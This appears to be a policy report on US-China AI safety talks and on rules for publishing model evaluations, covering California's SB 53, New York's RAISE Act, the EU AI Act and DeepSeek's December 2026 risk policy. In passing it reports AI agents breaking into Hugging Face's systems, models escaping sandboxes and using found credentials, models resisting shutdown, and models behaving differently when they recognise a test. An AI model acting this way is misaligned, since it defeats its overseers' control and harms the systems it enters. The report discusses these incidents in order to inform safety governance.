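Bessent came closest to the subject of evaluations in a speech on November 10, before the Shenzhen meeting. He expected the two governments to tell each other how best to test advanced models before companies release them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be an exchange of methods, so officials could compare how their countries' testers measure cyber capabilities without disclosing any model's results.

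No public account of the Shenzhen meeting confirms that even this took place. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it positive to have safeguards, "at least" at a minimal level, but when asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, as reported in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian news story. Trump and Xi also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin on strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. Putin mentioned AI only at a press conference, where he said that the three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of it, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký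 prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Officials may have compared testing methods in private, but neither side has announced it.

The most specific result was an agreement about weapons. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions" and "no major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The difference is large, because a drone choosing one target may involve a military decision without being a major operation. No written statement contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so nobody can look up which version the presidents agreed on. Readers have the same problem when a company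 says it tested its model thoroughly without publishing a report.

### Why the talks started anyway

The two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel when hardly any Chinese releases came with published safety results, which suggests that governments can talk about AI safety before companies disclose more. Chinese safety reports were rare both in 2024, when the Geneva talks stalled, and in 2026, when later talks led to a standing dialogue, so something else must explain the different outcomes.

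Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump has more freedom to approve discussions because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Incidents probably helped too. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, which made it easier to imagine a crisis with China.

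Knowing little about the other side can be a reason to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who said in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". By her reasoning, the fewer Chinese companies publish safety evaluations, the more Washington gains from a meeting. She also wanted to understand China's vulnerabilities and spoke of being able to exploit them, which gives Chinese officials a fairly good reason to tell the Americans as little as possible.

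Missing information may still limit how far the talks can go. At a Brookings event on October 6, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, and one of his reasons was that negotiators lack the data, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The article doesn't specify which data he meant, but safety reports could supply only a small part of what an arms control treaty would need. Negotiators would presumably also need to know the numbers of chips and the size of training runs.

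Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add to it over time. Published results would give officials something specific to discuss without asking anyone to declassify a document or hand over a trade secret. An American delegation could bring Anthropic's figures on models that leave their sandbox, and a Chinese delegation could bring the results of the shutdown tests that Concordia and Fangcun ran on DeepSeek's models.

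### Safety reports as a confidence-building measure

Diplomats call small steps of this kind confidence-building measures. They make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret, and so lower the risk of conflict, without limiting what weapons anyone may own. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European and North American states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. This helped neighbours tell an exercise from the start of an invasion.

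Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group. The participants identified six measures:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- model, transparency and system cards
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people to recognise AI-generated material
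- joint red-teaming and table-top exercises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

The September summit took up the first two, at least on paper. Safety reports belong to the third and could support the sixth. The proceedings also note that private companies make most of these models, so governments can't carry out every measure alone. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, had the same concern about the alert system that the United States proposed in September. He told Lim and Kok that the system could work as a confidence-building measure but had no role for the private sector.

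Suppose AI agents from an American company got into a Chinese power station's computers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline call claiming an accident would sound like an excuse, but it would be more believable if the developer had published a report months earlier showing that this model sometimes leaves its sandbox and uses credentials it finds outside. The report still wouldn't prove the claim, since a government planning an attack could use such a report as cover.

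Another advantage of a published report is that governments can read it even when their officials cannot reach each other. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to Schaefer's podcast, a major AI security incident could change how Beijing manages open-weight releases, but Beijing's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that it would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

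The two countries' armed forces already have a more mature arrangement than the AI dialogue. While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, naval officers from both sides met in Shanghai under a maritime safety agreement. They reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft over the past year and set topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The officers have agreed rules, and both crews can see when two ships pass too closely. The AI dialogue doesn't yet have a public definition of an incident, and nobody outside a laboratory knows about a worrying test result there until someone discloses it.

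### Publication, confidential exchange and verification

Governments can learn about each other's AI models in three different ways, and a result obtained in one way can't always replace a result obtained in another. People arguing publicly about AI agreements often group all three together as "transparency".

| Method | Who sees the result | What they learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone | What the developer claims about a named model | The developer chooses what to include |
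| Confidential exchange | Chosen officials or testers | Details too dangerous or too valuable to print | The public learns nothing, and the recipient might use the details to attack or compete |
| Verification | Inspectors with access of their own | Whether the other side is keeping a particular promise | It needs a precise promise and a degree of access that neither government has offered |

Suppose the two governments agreed that no company would release a model able to complete a certain simulated attack on a corporate network. A developer could publish a report that its model had failed to complete the attack. In a confidential exchange, its government could also share the settings and records of the failed attempts, so that foreign experts could judge whether the testers had tried hard enough. For verification, the foreign experts would have to run the attack themselves and confirm that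 the model they tested was the one being released.

That last check is simple once a model's weights are openly released. For a hosted model, or any model before release, it would depend on the developer giving access.

Safety reports are of even less use for verifying a slowdown. Companies publish them when they release a model, whereas a pause in training concerns models that don't exist yet. A company could publish excellent results for this year's model while secretly training one ten times larger. Inspectors would need evidence about chips, electricity and data centres to detect this, and no system card contains enough of it. People who want a jointly supervised slowdown still have good reasons to ask for published evaluations, but they would need a separate way to check that training had slowed.

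MacCarthy proposes moving in stages from sharing information towards verification. The dialogue would begin with information about risks and ways to assess and reduce them, with no expectation of an agreement. Later, a neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test models against those standards before release. Chinese open-weight models would also need a certificate, which the United States could enforce through the cloud companies and websites that distribute the models, such as Hugging Face.

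MacCarthy appeals to both countries' interest in market access. Without some assurance of safety, he expects each country to ban the other's best models, which would hurt the many American companies that build on Chinese ones. The early stage looks achievable, and Bessent's speech four months later described something close to it. The later stage is much less likely. MacCarthy hopes that China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one, but Chinese officials who already regard American safety warnings as commercially motivated would probably see an American certificate as a trade barrier.

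### Who could exchange results

On the Western side, the obvious partners are CAISI and UK AISI. Both test models themselves, and their joint assessment of Kimi K3 showed that two governments can test a model together and publish the results within a week. Both also belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, which started in November 2024 with ten members, including Japan, Singapore and the European Union but not China.

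China has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a coalition of existing Chinese institutions. It mainly represents China in international discussions, including with other countries' institutes, and also advises the government. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The leaders say the government supports them, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though the exact relationship is unclear.

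Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. If CAISI wanted to compare results on Kimi K3, CnAISDA could send very well-connected people but would have no measurements of its own to share. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia are among the Chinese organisations that do have measurements, but none of them speaks for the Chinese government in talks with Washington.

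The two roles could be combined without creating a new agency. CnAISDA could arrange the meetings, and the testing organisations could supply the staff and the data. They would need political approval. At the Brookings event, Chan said that even a limited official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top". The United States has an equivalent problem, because Bessent's Treasury has led the talks, while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip restrictions that China complains about most.

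Testers would probably find it easiest to start with problems that neither country has solved. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested at the same event that technical exchanges could cover tests for loss of control and models that behave differently once they recognise a test. The discussion also covered how to build sandboxes that models cannot escape. Chinese and American testers have both reported models that suspect they are being tested, and a way to handle this would help both countries without exposing a weakness in any company's product. Exchanging test questions about biological weapons would be far more sensitive, because the questions can reveal what each side considers dangerous.

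## Rules and standards for publishing evaluation results

A publication norm is a rule or promise about which evaluation results a developer makes public. The United States, the European Union, China and individual companies all have norms of some kind. These norms differ most in who can read the results. Anyone can read Anthropic's system cards, while a Chinese developer may give government officials a hundred-page assessment that the public never sees.

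Five choices define a norm:

- which developers and models it covers
- what event triggers the duty
- what the developer has to show
- who sees it, and by when
- what happens after a breach

A norm can look strict and still fail on one of these. For example, a duty to publish at "general availability" doesn't require developers to inform people who use a model during an experimental release, even if that release lasts for weeks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did.

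### Voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to publish a report on every significant new release, covering the results of adversarial testing and the safety evaluations they had run, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. Most later promises are vaguer about test results. But the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company did not have to report on a model less powerful than a competitor's existing one. They also set no deadline for the reports and no penalty for failing to publish them.

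The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had sixteen signatories from several countries, including Mistral, Naver and Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework and report publicly on how it was implementing the framework. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but it should still share the details with trusted bodies, such as its home government. Each company decides when the exception applies, and the commitments set no deadline for publishing a particular model's results. It is therefore hard to determine whether Google broke its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

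The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 closely resemble the Seoul commitments, sometimes word for word, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The signatories promise to be transparent with the government and the public about their models' capabilities and limitations, and to take suitable precautions for open-source projects, which matter more to Chinese companies than to most others. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not commit to setting red lines, which are levels of risk that a company will not exceed.

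These commitments may carry more weight in China than a similar pledge would in the United States. CAICT, which announced them, belongs to the industry ministry, and Singer points out that an earlier pledge from the same industry alliance preceded binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This suggests that the new commitments could also lead to binding rules. Two years after CAICT announced them, though, public results were still rare.

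President Trump and six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might improve a company's testing, but none of these measures requires anyone to publish results, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

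Companies can also rewrite voluntary policies that become inconvenient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks on four aspects of risk management, and the median score on each was between 16% and 21%. Some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without a clear justification. When a company doesn't log its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it had a good reason for a revision or was backing away from a commitment.

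### What California makes companies publish

California turned part of this voluntary practice into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

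The law covers anyone who has trained a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the law firm ZwillGen, all covered developers releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one must publish details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Only large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

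A smaller developer can therefore comply fully with a "transparency report" that contains no safety evaluation at all.

Even large developers have considerable freedom in what they disclose. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Refusal rates, privacy and most jailbreak results fall outside that definition unless they bear on such an incident. The law also doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. If Heron's developer wrote, "We assessed Heron under our framework, found no catastrophic risk and used no outside evaluators," it could fairly argue that it had complied, even though readers would learn little more than from "we tested it". Anthropic's system cards disclose far more than the law requires.

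Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. This is better than removing passages without notice, because readers know that something is missing and investigators can later compare the two versions.

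SB 53 also addresses unannounced changes to safety policies. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Critics who suspect that a company has weakened its policy can then at least compare the two versions and read the company's explanation. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

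Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if somebody's life is in danger. The state may pass these incident reports to the legislature or the federal government, but California's public records law does not apply to them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). California's handling of incidents is therefore closer to China's than the usual contrast between American openness and Chinese secrecy suggests, because in both places officials may learn of an accident that the public never hears about.

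A breach can cost up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as a "large" developer. The penalties apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can bring a case. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry OpenAI or Google more than the fine.

### New York and Illinois

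The original bill for New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to publish a redacted version of their safety protocol and given the state's attorney general access to the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended law is much closer to California's. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

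The main institutional difference is a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the office can adopt its own rules, so it might specify what a "summary" of a risk assessment must contain. That would help readers more than a third state law with the same wording. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Private citizens can't sue over a violation, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

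The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it doesn't bind anyone yet. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, and the Future of Life Institute describes its publication requirements in the same terms as those of the other two states.

### The European Union's reports to the regulator

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ training operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Every developer of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training data, but the act itself doesn't require developers to publish evaluation results.

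Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the European market, it prepares a Safety and Security Model Report and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim report. The AI Office receives the text without redactions, unless a national security law requires them.

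The Code requires signatories to publish a summary of their evaluation results and safeguards only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company that believes publication would add nothing can read this as permission not to publish. The summary gives high-level descriptions, and the signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

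This probably explains why Mistral has published no dangerous-capability results for its flagship model even though it signed the Code. A European company can satisfy a demanding regulator without publishing anything. The AI Office should receive more information about a model than California's attorney general does, but European readers have no firm right to see any of it. Which system is stricter depends on whether one cares more about supervision or public evidence.

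Meta refused to sign the Code, and the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act and show compliance in some other way. The Commission has been able to fine them only since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### China's filings and China's guidance

China's binding AI rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, and related rules on algorithms. Under them, a company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities.

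These assessments contain test results. In a 2024 technical document, the national standards committee TC260 tells companies to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and to get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The 5% limit serves the same purpose as the harmless questions in Anthropic's tests.

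A registered Chinese chatbot therefore has a refusal rate on file, but the internet regulator publishes the names of registered services and not their scores. On the scale of disclosure, this is equivalent to a developer saying it tested its product, except that the state backs the claim. The testing covers content safety, not weapons or loss of control. If the regulator added each service's refusal rates to its public list, many more Chinese products would have published safety results without any new testing.

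The AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, and the Carnegie Endowment described version 2.0, from September 2025, as non-binding. That version added the misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge to China's official list of AI risks and proposed a way of grading risks that industry regulators could adapt. TC260 published version 3.0 in September 2026. Antipov reports that this version officially warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being switched off.

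The warning matters to Chinese developers because they pay attention to officials' concerns. But the framework is not legally binding and does not require companies to publish anything. Citing version 3.0 as proof that China regulates catastrophic AI risks overstates the case, as does citing the lack of public results as proof that Beijing ignores these risks.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026

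DeepSeek has now gone further on paper than Chinese law requires. 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that the company's twelve-page document is a public summary of an internal framework. The document covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control includes models that copy themselves, seek power or resist attempts to change their goals.

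In each area, DeepSeek's testers are to assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They assess tendency separately because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) takes this distinction from the policy. DeepSeek then assigns the model one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models.

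| Level | Capability in that risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above those models, but below the frontier | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; a staged release to be considered; approval by an ethics committee |
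| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same analysis, showing an internally documented safety margin; approval by the committee |

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assigns the levels by risk area rather than by overall benchmark ranking, and assesses downloads separately from its hosted service. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release for download but still be available on DeepSeek's website, where the company can filter and monitor use.

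DeepSeek also promises to test a model without the filters used in its hosted service before releasing the weights. This is the right test for an open-weight model, and it was missing when DeepSeek cited its risk controls to defend R1. Accounts differ on which models the promise covers. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists the test as a condition for L2, while TechNode and 刘 report that it applies to every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to release. The difference matters for L1, where most small models would presumably fall.

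DeepSeek's policy makes two separate commitments about results, though much of the coverage mentions only one. For an L3 model, DeepSeek keeps the evidence of a sufficient safety margin inside the company. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest account of the policy, shows that DeepSeek also promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card is to confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release.

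If DeepSeek keeps this promise, its cards will contain most of what California requires of large developers, and they will appear with the weights instead of months later. Readers could check more if the summaries give actual scores than if they only confirm that an assessment took place.

One weakness of the levels is that they depend on what competitors have already released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of cyberattacks and the best hosted model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is L2. If another company then releases the weights of a model that scores 65, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, even though its capabilities have not changed. For a single release, DeepSeek could reasonably argue that its model now adds little danger, since criminals can already download a better one. But a series of small steps can still take the whole industry past a point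 at which everyone would once have stopped. The policy tells staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which may catch some of this gradual increase.

According to the policy text that Antipov quotes, the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. DeepSeek's ethics committee applies them. It has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts, 刘 reports. The committee has no independent majority, and the company faces no penalty for overriding it. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. That doubt applies equally to American companies' frameworks.

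### The norms compared

The table leaves out Illinois, whose public duty follows the same pattern as California's.

| Norm | Who is covered | Trigger | What the developer shows | To whom and when | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies that signed; models beyond the existing frontier | Significant public release | Safety evaluations and adversarial tests | Public, no deadline | Criticism |
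| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | Mainly the safety framework | How the company carries out its framework | Public, with details for trusted bodies | Criticism |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | No release date specified | Capabilities, limits and risks | Government and public | Criticism, perhaps official displeasure |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six American companies | Not tied to a release | Controls and an external audit | No duty to publish results reported | Nothing enforceable |
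| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; results only from large ones | New or substantially modified frontier model | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Public, by launch | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | Public, by launch, from 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, usually above 10²⁵ operations | Placing the model on the EU market | Full model report | AI Office around launch; public summary only where necessary | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
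| Chinese security assessment | Public services in China that can influence opinion | Before the service opens | Mostly content-safety results | Regulator | No legal launch; official penalties |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Developers, as advice | None | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | DeepSeek | Each general-purpose release | Summary of results and reasons; L3 margin stays internal | Public, with the release | Whatever DeepSeek decides |

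### Which laws reach a Chinese model used abroad?

If a hospital in Texas downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, several details determine whether any law entitles the hospital to a safety report.

China's registration rules cover only services offered to the public inside China. Antipov writes that Chinese companies that put model weights on international platforms have treated the weights as research tools. A model can therefore go through a long official assessment for its Chinese chatbot, while foreign users can download it with no documentation of that assessment.

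California's law contains no exemption for foreign companies, and it treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so releasing weights counts. The compute threshold is the larger obstacle. A common estimate of the number of operations *C* needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each word fragment, or token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is 3% of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. A model with the same number of active parameters would need about 450 trillion tokens to come under the Californian law.

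The formula leaves out later training stages, and newer Chinese models are larger, so some may have crossed the European threshold or even the American one. But a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training favours efficient developers such as DeepSeek, which became famous for its efficiency. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than those at the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

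Even if a foreign developer is above the threshold, California would still have to collect any penalty. It has some leverage over Alibaba, which does business in the United States, but much less over a Hangzhou company with no American assets. New York's act applies to models that developers make available in the state, but it doesn't shift the reporting duty to American firms that host or build on a foreign model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A New York cloud provider that offers a Chinese model to its customers therefore doesn't have to report on it.

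The EU has the strongest legal claim over foreign developers. Its AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and the Commission's guidelines say this includes uploading a model to a public download site. Open-source developers are exempt from some duties unless their model poses systemic risk, in which case a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes Europe from its licence, the duties can pass to a company that builds the model into a European product. Even if these rules worked as intended, the full report would go to the AI Office in Brussels, not to users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Texas.

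A government that wants reports on foreign open-weight models would do better to put some of the reporting duty on large hosts and commercial deployers, because they have offices in its jurisdiction. These companies could at least state whether the developer had supplied any evaluation results. This would burden companies that didn't train the model and may be unable to test it, and individuals could still download the weights elsewhere.

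### No known penalty for a missing report

No authority appears to have fined a developer over a missing safety report under any of these laws. The most obvious reason is that the laws are new. California's has applied for less than a year, the Commission gained its power to fine in August 2026, and New York's act has not yet taken effect. The lack of fines doesn't show that companies have complied or that the laws are ineffective.

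A case in California would probably depend on the meaning of "substantially modified", which SB 53 doesn't define. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro came out without its own system card two months after the law took effect, and it is unclear whether extra computing time alone counts as a substantial modification. A published opinion from the attorney general on this point would help both developers and users more than a higher maximum fine.

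### A short common minimum at launch

Under one proposal, every developer would publish the same short form on release day. The form for Heron could fit on one page. It would give the exact version, whether the weights are downloadable, which risks the developer tested, the result beside a human or earlier score, whether filters were on, who else tested the model, and why the company released it. The form would also need a box marked "not tested".

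The "not tested" box would let developers complete the disclosure form without running more tests. A developer with a bad result would have to lie on the form to pass as one that never tested, whereas now it can simply say nothing. The form would be equally useful for a Chinese start-up and an American one, and neither would have to reveal its training methods.

Critics can fairly object that companies tend to treat a minimum as a maximum, so one that now writes 300 pages might cut back to a single page. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote long system cards before any law required them, so they seem to have their own reasons. The risk that companies will disclose less is real, but it has to be weighed against the many releases that now come with no report. To limit paperwork for small variants, one form could cover a whole model family, as long as the developer listed the models and identified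 which ones it had tested.

### Verdicts without the dangerous detail

For evaluations of biological and cyberattack risks, a developer could publish only whether a model crossed a stated threshold. SB 53 already permits developers to redact the rest.

Readers can't check a verdict published without the evidence behind it. A company could set an easy test and truthfully report that its model did nothing alarming. Developers can partly address this by publishing the threshold and type of test before they have the results, but someone also needs to be able to inspect the withheld material later. California's five-year retention rule and its ban on misleading statements provide for that, at least where a court has jurisdiction over the company. An identically worded verdict from a developer outside any such court's jurisdiction would deserve less trust.

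### Reports to a trusted third party

Developers could instead give their full results to a body that keeps them confidential. The EU does this through the AI Office, and New York's original bill would have done something similar with safety protocols. Such a body can see details too dangerous to publish and, unlike readers of a public report, can ask the developer questions.

When the argument is between the United States and China, the third party in the proposal could be a body in each developer's own country, as the Seoul commitments suggest. Few companies in either country would send biological test results to the other's government, whether to CAISI or to a ministry in Beijing. Each national body could publish a register with the model's name, the date of the report and the risks it covered. China's regulator already publishes a list of registered services, so adding a column for risk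 areas would be a modest change.

People in other countries would still have to trust the government that keeps such a register to be honest. But they could check the claim that "Chinese developers don't test for biological risks" against an official record, instead of having to guess.

### Evaluators inside the company

The most intrusive proposal is to place independent evaluators inside a developer, with access to staff, internal documents and unreleased models. They could see whether the testers had enough time, whether management ignored a warning, and how a model behaved before its final safety training. Readers can rarely learn any of this from a published report, even a long one.

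Evaluators who depend on a company for office space, access and perhaps fees may become reluctant to embarrass it. Fixed terms and funding from outside the developer would help. The company may also block their findings, although the advance agreement described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would at least make the existence of the review public. Few organisations have the specialists for this work, so it could cover only a handful of frontier developers and would leave out the hundreds of smaller releases.

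In China, domestic evaluators are the only realistic candidates for observing a model during training in the near future. Concordia's commissioned assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows that a Chinese developer will pay for criticism it can't veto, but Concordia tested that model from the outside, after release. Access during training would be a much larger concession. Unlike the other three proposals, it would also give outsiders evidence about models that a company never releases.
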